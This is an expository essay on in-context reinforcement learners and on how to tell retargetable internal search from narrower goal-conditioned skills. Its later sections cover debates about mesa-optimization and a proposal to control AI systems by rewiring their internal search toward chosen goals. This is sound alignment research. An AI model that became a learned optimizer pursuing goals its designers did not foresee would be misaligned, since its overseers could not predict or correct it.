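# Retargeting In-Context Reinforcement Learners Through Rewards, Within and Across Environment Families

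## In-context reinforcement learning and environment families

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. This usually involves changing a neural network's weights, but an in-context reinforcement learner improves at a new task while its weights stay fixed. It keeps a record of its observations, actions and rewards, and its behaviour changes as the record grows. It acquires this ability during meta-training, an earlier and much longer phase in which a training algorithm sets its weights over many tasks.

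*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows in-context reinforcement learning in a small test environment called Dark Room. An agent starts each 20-step episode at the centre of a 9 × 9 grid and observes only its own coordinates. At each step it can move left, right, up or down, or stay where it is. One unmarked square gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent reaches it. The agent wanders at first, but once it has found the rewarding square, it gets back there sooner in later episodes, although its weights have not changed.

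Now suppose the movement keys are scrambled, so that "left" moves the agent up and "up" leaves it in place, while the grid and the reward stay the same. Whether the agent copes depends heavily on its training. A network trained on only one key layout has had no chance to learn that a key's effect can change. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, built a network for scrambled keys, and it handled scramblings it had not encountered before.

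In-context reinforcement learners often adapt to a new goal in a familiar kind of environment, but they often fail when the rules or the observation format are new. Meta-training may produce a retargetable search process, which accepts any goal from a broad class and returns a good plan for it, or a narrower skill that covers only the goals and environments used in training. We need to define what counts as a new goal and what counts as a new environment before we can use the evidence to decide between these possibilities.

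### States, rewards and hidden tasks

The standard model of a reinforcement-learning task is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities are called the dynamics. The agent also receives a numerical reward, given by the reward function R(s, a). The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return over an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. The discounted return is G = Σₜ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ lies between 0 and 1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return in one such process.

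When there are many tasks, the agent does not know which one it is in. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) treats the task's identity as a hidden part of the state. The full state consists of the task and the agent's situation within it, but at each step the agent observes only its situation, its previous action and its previous reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy does not need to see rewards, since only the training algorithm uses them. Here the reward has to be an input, because in an environment like Dark Room nothing else reveals the goal. This input also makes retargeting possible, because a change in the rewards can change what the agent pursues while its weights stay frozen.

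### Two nested loops

Meta-training is the outer loop. It draws a task from a distribution p(M), lets the network act in it for a trial of one or more episodes, and adjusts the weights so that the network does better on such trials. The inner loop is what happens within a trial, as the agent adapts to the task in front of it. Beck and colleagues write the outer objective, in slightly simplified form, as

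J(θ) = E over tasks M from p(M) of [ the sum of G(τ) over episodes K to H ]

where θ stands for the weights, H for the length of the trial in episodes, and K for the first episode whose return counts. If K is 0 the agent has to earn from its first step. A larger K gives it some free episodes in which a risky move costs nothing, and the exploration it learns will differ accordingly.

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) separates gradient-based methods, which find good starting weights and keep updating them in the inner loop on a new task, from memory-based methods. In-context reinforcement learners are memory-based. Their policy has the form π(a | s, C), where C is the context, most simply the record of the trial so far, and only C changes at test time. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies their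 characteristic sign as in-context improvement, which means that performance rises as C fills with information about the task.

### Three training recipes

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) applied reinforcement learning to the learning process itself. In each trial, the agent plays several episodes in a newly drawn decision process. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers (its hidden state) from one step to the next. At every step it receives the environment's current state, its last action, its last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only when a new trial begins.

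Training maximizes the total discounted reward over the whole trial. An agent that uses its first episode to look for the exit of a maze can make up the lost reward in the second, so it learns to explore without being programmed to. The name RL² reflects this use of reinforcement learning to learn a reinforcement-learning algorithm. A slow, general-purpose algorithm tunes the network's weights over very many trials, and the fast algorithm that results runs in the network's activations.

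**Algorithm Distillation.** Laskin and colleagues replaced reward maximisation with prediction. They first ran a conventional reinforcement-learning algorithm separately on each of many tasks and saved every run in full, from the early fumbling to the competent end. For the Dark Room environments they collected 2,000 such histories. They then trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to predict each action in a history from everything before it. The loss is

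L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ), summed over tasks n and steps t

with hₜ₋₁ the history so far and oₜ the current observation. The source algorithm gets better as its history goes on, so a network that merely repeats the behaviour in its context will predict the next actions badly. It has to predict slightly better behaviour than it has just seen. For this the context must be long enough to contain visible progress, and in these experiments near-optimal learning took contexts of two to four episodes. At test time the context starts empty and the transformer fills it with its own steps.

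**The Decision-Pretrained Transformer.** Lee and colleagues also used prediction, with a different target. Their procedure samples a task, a dataset D of interactions from that task (each entry a state, an action, the next state and a reward), and a separate query state. It labels the query state with the best action for the task. The transformer sees D and the query state and has to predict the label, and it has to do so for every initial portion of D, from a single entry up to the full set:

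minimise −Σⱼ log M_θ(a* | s_query, Dⱼ)

In Lee and colleagues' 10 × 10 version of Dark Room, a random policy generated the datasets, and the label was the next step on a direct route to the goal. Whoever prepares the data must therefore know the goal or have a good policy, though Lee and colleagues found that actions from a separately trained agent could replace optimal ones with a small loss in performance. After training, the network can use a supplied dataset or start with none and collect its own.

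Exploration arises differently in each method. RL² agents explore because the information they gain raises their reward over the trial. In Algorithm Distillation, the transformer explores because it imitates a source algorithm that explored. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer explores without being trained to, because with little data it spreads its predictions over several actions, and the agent samples its actions from those predictions.

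Each recipe scores the network on tasks from a single distribution, and those tasks normally share a format. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), which offers a common mathematical framework for supervised recipes including Lee and colleagues', assumes that all environments have the same number of rounds and the same state, action and reward spaces. Meta-training does not directly train the network's behavior on tasks outside its distribution.

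### What makes an environment family

An environment family is a set of tasks that share an observation and action format and differ only in stated factors. As a contextual decision process it has the form

M_c = (S, A, P_c, R_c, O_c)

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, and O_c the rule that turns a state into an observation. Each value of c picks out one ordinary task. The literature calls c the context too, which invites confusion with the record in a transformer's input, so "task parameter" is a safer name. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a general version in which c determines everything about the task except its set of actions, and stays constant within an episode. For an in-context learner it has to stay constant for the whole trial, or what the agent found out in one episode would be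 of no use in the next.

*Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a toy example of why c matters. An agent chooses action 0 or 1, and c is hidden and also either 0 or 1. The reward is 1 if the action differs from c and 0 if it matches. A policy without access to c cannot know which action is right. With memory, the same agent can infer c from the action and reward of a single try and then choose correctly, which is about the simplest case of retargeting.

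In Dark Room the factors look like this:

- **Reward.** R_c pays 1 on a goal square g_c, and a new c moves the square.
- **Dynamics.** Scrambled keys replace P(s′ | s, a) with P(s′ | s, σ_c(a)), where σ_c is a reordering of the keys. Five keys allow 120 orderings. In a physical simulation the changing factor might be gravity or the weight of a payload.
- **Observations.** O_c might report mirrored coordinates or add sensor noise. Swapping the two coordinates for a camera image is a larger step, since the network's input then has a different shape.
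- **Actions.** A sixth key, or a joystick, changes A itself. The formula holds A fixed, so this always leads out of the family. Scrambled keys are a borderline case in everyday speech, but the set of keys is the same and only their effects differ, which makes them a change of dynamics.

Authors define environment families slightly differently. Biedenkapp's definition lets the task parameter alter dynamics, rewards and starting states and has no separate observation rule, while *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) makes the observation rule depend on the parameter as well. Hoppmann and Scholz note that tasks in one distribution generally share an observation space by convention, not necessity. Because this convention is widespread, experiments vary goals and physical constants far more readily than observation formats.

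### When an environment is new

Whether a test environment is new depends on which factors meta-training varied. A within-family test uses a held-out task that differs from the training tasks only in factors that meta-training varied, with values inside the trained range. An across-family test changes a factor that meta-training held fixed, or introduces a new observation or action format. An extrapolation test moves a varied factor outside its trained range, for example by setting gravity to four times its normal value when meta-training varied it between half and twice normal.

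Lee and colleagues' two grid experiments show how the labels can be swapped. In the first, they kept the keys fixed and varied the goal, using 80 squares for training and holding out 20. In the second, they fixed the goal in a corner and varied the order of the keys, holding out 20 orderings.

| Test task | Meta-training varied only the goal | Meta-training varied only the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen goal square, familiar keys | within-family | across-family |
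| Unseen key order, goal in the corner | across-family | within-family |
| Camera image in place of coordinates | across-family | across-family |

Lee and colleagues describe the second experiment as generalisation to new dynamics, which is accurate in that the network had never encountered those key orders. It had encountered other key orders, though, so the result is evidence about adaptation within a family. It doesn't show how a network that had encountered only one fixed layout would behave.

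The term "out of distribution" should be used with the same care. Laskin and colleagues applied it to a test on a bandit, a problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses among arms with unknown payoffs. The better rewards lay under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. This reversal is a real challenge for a network that has learned to favour odd arms. But about one in twenty training tasks favoured even arms, so by the definitions used here this is a within-family test with a shifted mix of tasks. Kirk and colleagues note more generally that "generalisation" is underspecified without further assumptions, and that improving it in some settings could harm it in others.

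### Rewards, demonstrations and other evidence

An agent can also do well in a new task by copying an expert's path to the goal from its context, in which case the rewards along the path may play no part. Laskin and colleagues distinguish between learning from a supplied prompt or demonstration and learning incrementally from one's own behaviour. The literature does not always make this distinction. Moeini and colleagues define reinforcement learning broadly enough to include imitation, so their survey includes some methods that rely on expert prompts and perform worse when the prompt is poor.

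To isolate the effect of training on learning histories, Laskin and colleagues trained a comparison network on expert behaviour alone, with the same long contexts. After a mediocre demonstration, it stayed at roughly the demonstration's level, whereas the network trained on full learning histories kept improving. An earlier system, DeepMind's Gato, is an extreme case. It adapts to a new task from an expert demonstration and models states and actions but not rewards, so changing the reward cannot redirect it.

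However, a network does not necessarily imitate the data it is given. Lee and colleagues filled the context with random movements, and when those movements had reached the goal, the network went straight to it, which copying a random walk would not produce. A sharper test would keep the recorded states and actions and move only the reward labels to a different square. A network that uses rewards should then head for the new square, while one that copies would repeat the recorded moves.

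In a cold start, the context begins empty, so the agent has no demonstration to copy, but its success does not establish that it used rewards. It may infer the task from observations, which is why Laskin and colleagues chose environments where this is hard. It may also learn from transitions. In the scrambled-key experiment, the goal never moves, so an agent can learn what each key does by watching where it ends up, then walk to the usual corner without using rewards. Success in this experiment is adaptation to new dynamics, not retargeting.

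## What would separate retargetable search from goal-conditioned competence

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, defined general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Wentworth calls such a process retargetable because a different goal yields a different plan. A route-finder on a road map is an example, since it accepts any start and any destination on the map.

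Under this definition, a search process need not generate whole plans and discard the bad ones. Wentworth points out that even A*, a classic route-finding algorithm, doesn't do this. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it finds routes to intermediate points such as Sacramento and Portland, and uses estimates to decide which to extend. The process also need not solve every possible problem, which no efficient algorithm could do.

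Under an older, stricter definition, which alignment researcher Abram Demski quotes in *Selection vs Control*, an optimizer is a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. Applying this definition requires looking inside the network. Wentworth's can be applied from outside, by giving the network many goals and scoring the plans, but it doesn't specify how broad a "fairly broad range" must be.

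### What the definition leaves out

Wentworth treats search as one part of general problem solving, alongside gathering information, building and updating a model of the world, and carrying out a plan. A network could therefore contain an excellent search process and still fail in a new environment because it can't learn the new rules. Suppose a Dark Room agent's weights store what each key does, and the agent plans by chaining moves until they reach the rewarded square. It can plan a new route if the reward moves, but if someone scrambles the keys, it will still plan for the old layout and walk the wrong way.

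Wentworth also argues that the shortcuts a search relies on, its heuristics, tend to depend on the environment but not on the goal. A* ranks each point n that it might extend by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the length of the route to n so far and h(n) estimates the distance still to go. One way to get an estimate is to drop some of the problem's constraints, which Wentworth calls relaxation. In a maze without walls, the shortest route to the goal is a straight line, so a usable estimate for the real maze is

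h(x, y) = √((x − x_g)² + (y − y_g)²)

with the goal at (x_g, y_g). The formula works for any goal in the maze. But if the maze has doors that teleport the agent, the estimate can be badly wrong wherever the goal is. Wentworth's explanation is that an environment imposes the same constraints on everyone who acts in it, whatever they want. Heuristics derived from those constraints serve many goals, and they can all stop working when the constraints change.

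A network that succeeds on new goals but fails on new dynamics could therefore still be using search, with a fixed model and environment-specific heuristics. It could also be using a learned mapping from goals to behaviour. This pattern alone is not enough to tell which.

### Whether a search would accept a new goal

Wentworth's claim about heuristics is disputed, most directly in the comments on his post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. The post proposes controlling an AI system by "retargeting the search". It assumes that the system has internal concepts that people can identify, and that it contains a retargetable search process. Researchers would locate the search process and the concept they want the system to pursue, then rewire the search to aim at that concept. This changes the goal from inside the network, whereas an in-context reinforcement learner receives its goal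 through rewards. Both require a planner that works for whatever goal it is given.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that trained networks would contain such a planner, because search takes more computation than heuristics. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then its success would depend mostly on generating good candidates. If training has tuned the generator to one goal, a model given a new goal will have to select from candidates suited to the old one. Shah made the same point about A*, where one would have to replace the heuristic as well as the goal.

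Wentworth replied that relaxation produces heuristics automatically, and that a heuristic such as straight-line distance works for almost any destination. Shah then distinguished a system that calls a search subroutine on many subgoals from one that is itself a single search for a fixed goal. He saw no reason why training would not fill the second kind with shortcuts specific to its goal. Wentworth had the subroutine in mind. A search that breaks a problem into subproblems has to accept many goals, even if the system has only one final goal. Shah granted that a trained network could have this structure but still expected networks to be tuned closely to their training domains.

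Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for winning. Suppose someone changed its objective to maximising the largest number of pawns it ever has on the board. Its search procedure could use the new objective, but its heuristics and tables of solved endgames would no longer help. Stockfish would therefore do poorly at the new goal, even though it searches and the environment is familiar.

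In-context reinforcement learners are partly protected against this problem, because meta-training varies their goals and penalises heuristics that serve only one. But this protection covers only the kinds of goal used in training. If every training goal is to reach a square, the heuristics may be good for reaching squares and useless for visiting every square once. An agent that searches could therefore fail on an unusual goal because of its heuristics, which makes the failure weaker evidence against search than it first appears.

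There are also reasons to expect search. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* argues that search generalises well across diverse environments because it works out the best action for each task. Without search, the training algorithm has to find heuristics that work for every task the network will meet. Search's advantage grows when most tasks are new. Wentworth adds that training favours compact solutions, and one general planner can take less space than many specialised ones. Both arguments are weak for Dark Room, where a network needs little capacity to store directions to each of at most 81 goal squares. They are stronger for agents trained on more goals and layouts than a network could store separately.

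### Following new rewards without search

An agent can respond immediately to new rewards without planning. For example, it can use successor features, which are stored predictions of what will happen after each action.

Let φ be a list of numbers describing what happens at a step, such as whether the agent has just arrived at a certain exit. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, r = φ · w, where w holds the value of each feature. For an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows some policy π, the successor features are the expected discounted totals

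ψ(s, a) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ φₜ₊ₖ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a ]

The weights w are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum, and the expected return is

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

A network could store ψ in its weights, estimate w from the rewards in its context, and choose the action with the largest Q. This choice takes one multiplication and one comparison for each action.

Consider a fork where the left path leads to a red exit and the right path to a blue one. The two features record arrival at red and at blue, so ψ(left) = (1, 0) and ψ(right) = (0, 1). The table shows the agent's choice when the reward moves, and then when the exits swap places.

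| Situation | w | Q(left) | Q(right) | Choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at red | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | left | red exit, reward 1 |
| Reward at blue | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | right | blue exit, reward 1 |
| Reward at red, exits swapped | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | left | blue exit, reward 0 |

Changing w from (1, 0) to (0, 1) redirects the agent immediately, but swapping the exits sends it the wrong way because the stored ψ still describes the old layout.

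Further experience may not correct the error. When the agent turns left and reaches the blue exit, it receives no reward, as w = (1, 0) implies. Its estimate of w was already correct and doesn't change, so it turns left again. To recover, it has to revise ψ from the transitions it observes, and it is unlikely to have learned to do this unless the exits moved during meta-training.

A search process with a fixed map would make the same three choices, so the fork does not distinguish the two mechanisms. The search would look up where each path leads, compare the exits with the goal, and go left after the swap.

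Successor features arguably even satisfy Wentworth's definition, since they accept infinitely many values of w and return a good action for each. But their range of goals is limited, partly because the reward must be a weighted sum of the stored features. A reward for opening a door only after picking up a key does not fit if the features only count keys picked up and doors opened, because a weighted sum adds a separate reward for each.

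The other limit comes from π, the policy assumed after the first action. Suppose the left path leads to a second fork, with a red exit one way and a green exit the other, and π always turns towards red. Then ψ(left) contains a zero for green, so a reward at the green exit, however large, adds nothing to the predicted value of going left. Storing a separate ψ for each of several policies helps, but an exit that none of those policies reaches still has a predicted value of zero. A search with an accurate map could find that exit.

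### Recognising the task and recalling a policy

A simpler mechanism uses the rewards only to identify the task. The network works out from its context C which training task k it is probably in, and then runs the policy it has stored for that task:

π(a | s, C) = π_k(a | s), where k is the task that best fits C

A Bayesian version would weigh several tasks by their probabilities instead of choosing one. In Dark Room, finding the reward identifies the goal square, and the network uses directions it has already learned to reach it.

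Success on held-out squares rules out a strict lookup table, which should fail there because it has no entry for them, but it rules out little else. Neural networks seldom store cases so separately. A network trained on 80 of 100 squares could learn a smooth function from goal coordinates to directions that also works on the other 20. Such a function is the simplest form of goal-conditioned competence, and successor features are a more flexible form.

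Demski calls the same idea "task location", a term he took from a debate about the language model GPT-3. On this view, GPT-3 probably used a few worked sums to identify the text as arithmetic, which it could already do, rather than to learn arithmetic. Demski would count a system as a learned learner only if it had acquired a general-purpose learning algorithm, as opposed to being a very good model that conditions on what it has observed.

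He also uses weather prediction to show how gradually one turns into the other. A model might first learn that rain tends to follow rain, and then that longer wet spells are more likely to continue, so its forecasts improve as a wet spell goes on. If the patterns also change over time, the model has to infer the current one from recent days. By then it resembles a learning algorithm, although at each stage it has only become a better predictor of its data.

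### The dispute over Botvinick's learning algorithms

In 2020, users of the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked discussion sites, debated these distinctions after a post about work by the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick and his colleagues at DeepMind. Botvinick's team had used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on a series of bandit problems, and the network kept improving on new problems after they froze its weights. They concluded that a second learning algorithm had emerged in the network's activations. Some readers took this as evidence for mesa-optimization, in which training produces a model that is itself an optimizer.

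Nevan Wichers objected that a very simple rule could produce the same behaviour: 90% of the time, choose the image that yielded the most reward over the last ten steps, and otherwise choose at random. Following this rule doesn't require considering possible actions or evaluating their consequences. Another commenter replied that researchers in the field think these networks do more than that, and keep the running statistics an ideal decision-maker would need. This is a more sophisticated use of rewards, but it still doesn't require search.

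Demski responded to Wichers by distinguishing mesa-search from mesa-control. A mesa-searcher compares several possibilities and selects one. A mesa-controller resembles a thermostat or a guided missile, which keeps moving towards its target without comparing alternatives. Demski accepted that the bandit results gave no evidence of search. He still thought a learned reinforcement-learning algorithm was more worrying than a collection of thermostat-like rules, because it could adapt to new situations and behave in ways its designers had not foreseen.

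Shah went further, arguing that no policy can do well in these bandit problems without using past rewards, because the best arm changes from one episode to the next. The optimal policy has to try the arms and then favour the one with the best rewards. Reinforcement learning often finds near-optimal policies, so anyone familiar with the theory should have expected a network that appears to learn. Shah compared it with a network that plays Pong and uses the ball's position to decide where to move. He was willing to say that learning took place in the activations, but he considered the result "~zero evidence" that the weights encoded a search algorithm.

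The post's author asked why experienced researchers had found the result surprising if it was so obvious. He also cited agents from related work that quickly find maze exits, and said it was hard to imagine how they could do this without something like search. One experiment in that line of work tried to distinguish look-ahead planning from simpler learning, and its authors favoured planning. Shah answered that if "search" is this broad, any generally intelligent policy performs it by definition, so no experiment can provide evidence for or against it.

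The commenter Vaniver questioned whether the distinction between search and control mattered much, because control elements might be combined to approximate search well. Vaniver did think it mattered whether a system learns new tasks or only locates old ones, since a system that learns may gain abilities nobody expected. Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the original work on mesa-optimization, agreed with Shah that the bandit result followed from the set-up. The training algorithm can update the weights only after the network has acted, so any learning needed to choose the action has to happen inside the network.

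Daniel Kokotajlo at first called learning with frozen weights "crazy" and thought it made mesa-optimization look likely, but he became less sure after reading Shah's comment. Demski revised his post to say that the paper offered only a little evidence. He still expected systems to move from locating tasks towards learning them, and he thought the training data would then constrain their behaviour less.

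The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that a learning algorithm produced by training can be faster than the algorithm that trained it because it specialises, which is a reason to expect narrow learners. His example was Dactyl, OpenAI's robotic hand, whose recurrent network adapts within a few attempts to many variations of the hand. The same network would be useless for the video game Dota 2, but the general algorithm that trained it would work on both. He also argued that a transformer can recompute from its full history whatever a recurrent network carries in its hidden state, so the dispute applies to both architectures.

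Shah's argument is strong for behaviour inside the training distribution. Optimality determines what an agent should do after each history, but not how the agent computes it. At the fork with fixed exits, agents that use search, stored successor features or a table of two policies all go left for red and right for blue. Telling them apart requires tests whose answers training did not already supply, so no amount of testing on those two tasks would be enough.

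### Tests that separate the candidates

The table gives each candidate's prediction for six such tests. The search column assumes a planner that can update its map from its context. A planner with a fixed map would fail the blocked-path test even though it searches.

| Test | Search over a model | Stored successor features | Task recognition and a recalled policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal outside the training range | Reaches it if the map covers the place | Reaches it only if stored features and policies cover it | Heads for a similar trained goal, or behaves erratically |
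| Combined goals | Finds a route that serves both, in a required order if necessary | Handles weighted sums; fails on "A, then B" unless a feature encodes the order | Pursues one goal or wavers, unless training included the combination |
| Reward moved mid-run | Replans once it registers the new goal | Redirects once it re-estimates w | Switches once it identifies a different task |
| Blocked path | Takes a detour, even one it has never used | Keeps choosing the old route until it relearns ψ | Repeats the stored route, unless training included such detours |
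| Extra computation before acting | Plans better, mainly on long problems | Gains nothing once w is known | Gains nothing once the task is known |
| Edited internal goal representation | Pursues the new goal, including untrained ones | Pursues goals that some w can express | Runs the matching trained policy; erratic for untrained goals |

**New and combined goals.** Success on a new goal is more informative than failure. A network that reaches goals far outside its training range probably isn't recalling stored policies, though a mapping from goals to behavior could also succeed if it happens to extend smoothly beyond that range. Failure may only mean that the network can't represent the new goal, or that its heuristics don't suit that goal, as in the Stockfish example. Combined goals avoid part of this problem because each component can be familiar. In Dark Room, for example, a second square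 could give reward only after the agent has visited the first. An agent trained only on single squares would then have to pursue two familiar goals in the right order.

All three candidates can pass a test that moves the reward mid-run, so the test reveals little about planning, but it does show how the network infers its goal. Since the task usually stays constant within a trial, a network may learn that rewards never move. It might then keep returning to the old square even if it has an excellent planner.

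Blocking a path can distinguish search from stored successor features if the agent discovers the block far from the start. In a long maze with a short route and a longer one, the experimenter places the agent near the far end of the short route, lets it run into a new wall, and returns it to the start. A search process that has added the wall to its map will take the longer route immediately. Stored successor features at the start will still favour the short route, because the agent's experience near the wall has not changed the predictions made further back. However, if meta-training included many blocked mazes, a network could have memorised common detours, so the test should then use wall arrangements that were left out of training.

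**Extra computation.** Some recurrent networks can run for additional internal steps while the environment is paused. If the extra steps produce better plans, and the gain grows with the length of the plan required, the network is probably computing its plans at run time. The goal has to be clear beforehand, because the network might otherwise use the extra steps to infer it. A lack of improvement is weaker evidence against search, since a transformer with a fixed number of layers may perform a short search within them and be unable to continue it. Demski also raises the possibility that a fast network could memorise the answers a search would have found, and so behave like a searcher without searching.

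**Editing the goal.** Researchers first have to find the activations that represent the current goal, then overwrite them without changing the rewards or observations. Replacing one trained goal with another should redirect the agent under any of the three mechanisms, so success would show only that the representation controls behaviour. A more revealing test is to insert a goal that never occurred in training and that no weighting of known features can express. Wentworth's proposal depends on the network responding correctly to such edits. If Shah is right that networks are tuned closely to their training domains, the agent may pursue familiar goals but behave uselessly when given unfamiliar ones. The edit may also fail because the researchers wrote the new goal in a form the network cannot use, so they need to show that they can encode familiar goals correctly before drawing conclusions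 from unfamiliar ones.

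## What meta-training theory predicts for new rewards and new environments

Perfect meta-training would produce a network with the highest achievable average return on the training tasks. Such a network would act as if it had started with the training distribution as its prior over tasks and updated that prior by Bayes' rule after every step. This standard account predicts what the network does after any history that a training task could have produced. It does not cover other histories, which new environments often produce.

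### How training on many tasks leads to Bayesian updating

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, begin with prediction. The training procedure draws a task M from p(M), generates a sequence from it, and penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each next symbol. The network never observes M. Consider all the training sequences that begin with the same history h. They come from different tasks, in the proportions

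p(M | h) = p(M) P(h | M) / Σ p(M′) P(h | M′), summing over all tasks M′

By Bayes' rule, these proportions are the posterior p(M | h). The prediction with the lowest average loss after h is the average of the tasks' own predictions, weighted by this posterior. A network that minimises the loss has to output this average, although it need not compute the posterior explicitly.

In one example from Ortega and colleagues, each task is a coin with an unknown bias. If all biases are equally likely, the correct probability of heads on the next toss, after n heads in t tosses, is (n + 1)/(t + 2). Only the counts matter, so head-tail and tail-head should lead to the same internal state. They trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states. The plot closely resembled the lattice of head and tail counts that the theory predicts.

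An agent also chooses actions. Its choices carry no evidence about the task, because it made them without knowing M, so the update uses only the environment's response:

p(M | h, a, r, s′) ∝ p(M | h) · P_M(r, s′ | s, a)

The Bayes-optimal policy then picks the action with the highest value

Q(h, a) = E[ r + max Q(h′, a′) over next actions a′ ]

where h′ is the history after the new step, and the expectation covers both the tasks in p(M | h) and the possible outcomes of a. (The formula leaves out discounting.) An action can have a high value because it is likely to earn a reward now, or because its outcome will help the agent choose better later.

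RL² pushes a network towards this policy by training it to maximise average reward over whole trials. However, Ortega and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that training finds the best solution. Whether it does depends on the architecture, its memory capacity and the optimiser.

Prediction-based methods have other targets. A network trained to predict the best action for each task, as in the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns Thompson sampling, which draws one task from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one. This minimises prediction error but does not generally maximise return. Algorithm Distillation trains the network to imitate a source algorithm, and *Transformers as Decision Makers* points out that if the source performs poorly, the network will too, however many histories it trains on.

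### The posterior-sampling theorem

Lee and colleagues prove an exact version of this result for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. They compare it with posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to tasks with many steps. At the start of each episode, a posterior sampler draws one task from its posterior given the dataset D, then follows the best policy for that task until the episode ends. Let the sampler's prior be the training distribution. The theorem states that, for every test task M,

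P_network(ξ | D, M) = P_sampler(ξ | D, M)

where ξ is any sequence of states and actions in an episode. The network and the sampler therefore behave identically.

The proof assumes that the network's predictions exactly match the training distribution's conditional probabilities for every input, and that the training data cover enough cases for all those probabilities to be defined. The procedure that collected the datasets must also have chosen its actions from the observed history alone, without private knowledge of the task. Expert demonstrations violate this condition because the expert's choices reveal the task.

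The theorem also requires changing the method so that the network receives the states and actions of the current episode. The network needs them to keep acting on the task it has implicitly sampled. Otherwise, it might head for one possible goal at one step and a different goal at the next. The change makes no difference in bandits, where an episode lasts one step. For longer tasks, Lee and colleagues describe their original method as a convenient approximation.

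The test task can be anything, but the theorem guarantees only that the network matches the sampler. If the sampler's prior leads it to search in the wrong place, the network will do the same.

### Searching for a goal outside the training range

As an example, an agent moves along a row of eight cells, numbered from left to right. It starts in cell 1 and can move left, move right or stay. It observes its cell number and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in the goal cell. Meta-training places the goal in one of cells 1 to 4 with equal probability, and the extrapolation test places it in cell 6.

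Each visit without a reward rules out one cell. The table gives the posterior after each visit and the probability of the outcome under the agent's beliefs before that visit.

| Outcome | Goal in 1 | Goal in 2 | Goal in 3 | Goal in 4 | Probability of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | – |
| No reward in cell 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| No reward in cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
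| No reward in cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| No reward in cell 4 | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0 |

A Bayes-optimal agent walks steadily to the right. A posterior sampler may be slower, because if it samples cell 2 as the goal, it walks there and stays for the rest of the episode. Once either agent has found no reward in the first three cells, it is certain that the goal is in cell 4. When cell 4 gives no reward either, every hypothesis from training has probability zero, and Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero.

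From this point on, training no longer determines what the network does, because no training trial contained this history and the network's response to it never affected the training score. One network might continue to cell 6, another might search cells 1 to 4 again, and a third might stay in cell 4, yet all three could have had the same perfect average return in training. As Ortega and colleagues note, a network's accuracy on combinations of input and memory that never occurred in training depends on how well it generalises. Moeini and colleagues report the hypothesis that early in-context reinforcement learners relied on recognising the most similar training task. A network that did this would probably stay in or near cell 4.

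New dynamics can rule out every hypothesis even sooner. Suppose the goal is in cell 3, but the left and right keys are swapped, which never happened in meta-training. The agent presses "right" in cell 1, hits the left wall and stays in cell 1. That outcome had probability zero in every training task, so the posterior is undefined after a single step. If meta-training had swapped the keys in half its trials, the agent could have inferred the layout from the same key press.

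The prediction changes if the goal cell gives a reward only 90% of the time. One unrewarded visit to each of cells 1 to 4 then multiplies the probability of every hypothesis by 0.1, and after rescaling each is back at 1/4. The posterior is well defined, and a Bayes-optimal agent searches the same four cells again. It never chooses to look in cell 6, even if it could easily plan a route there. It fails because of its beliefs about where the goal can be, so we can't infer anything from the failure about its ability to plan.

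In principle, a small change to training would be enough. If rewards were reliable again and one training trial in a thousand placed the goal somewhere in cells 5 to 8, four unrewarded visits would leave a probability of 1/4 on each of those cells, and the ideal agent would keep walking. A real network might not learn this from so few examples.

### Comparing unknown goals with unknown dynamics

Identifying new dynamics can take about as much information as identifying a new goal. Information can be measured in bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one possibility. In a 10 × 10 Dark Room, identifying one goal among 100 equally likely squares takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, and identifying one ordering of five action keys among the 120 possible takes log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits. In this example, the difference is probably too small to explain why in-context reinforcement learners often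 fail in new environments.

The two are almost equal, so dynamics are not inherently harder to identify. Whether meta-training varied them matters much more. If every training task used the same key layout, an ideally trained network starts with no uncertainty about the keys, because checking them during training would have taken time without increasing its reward.

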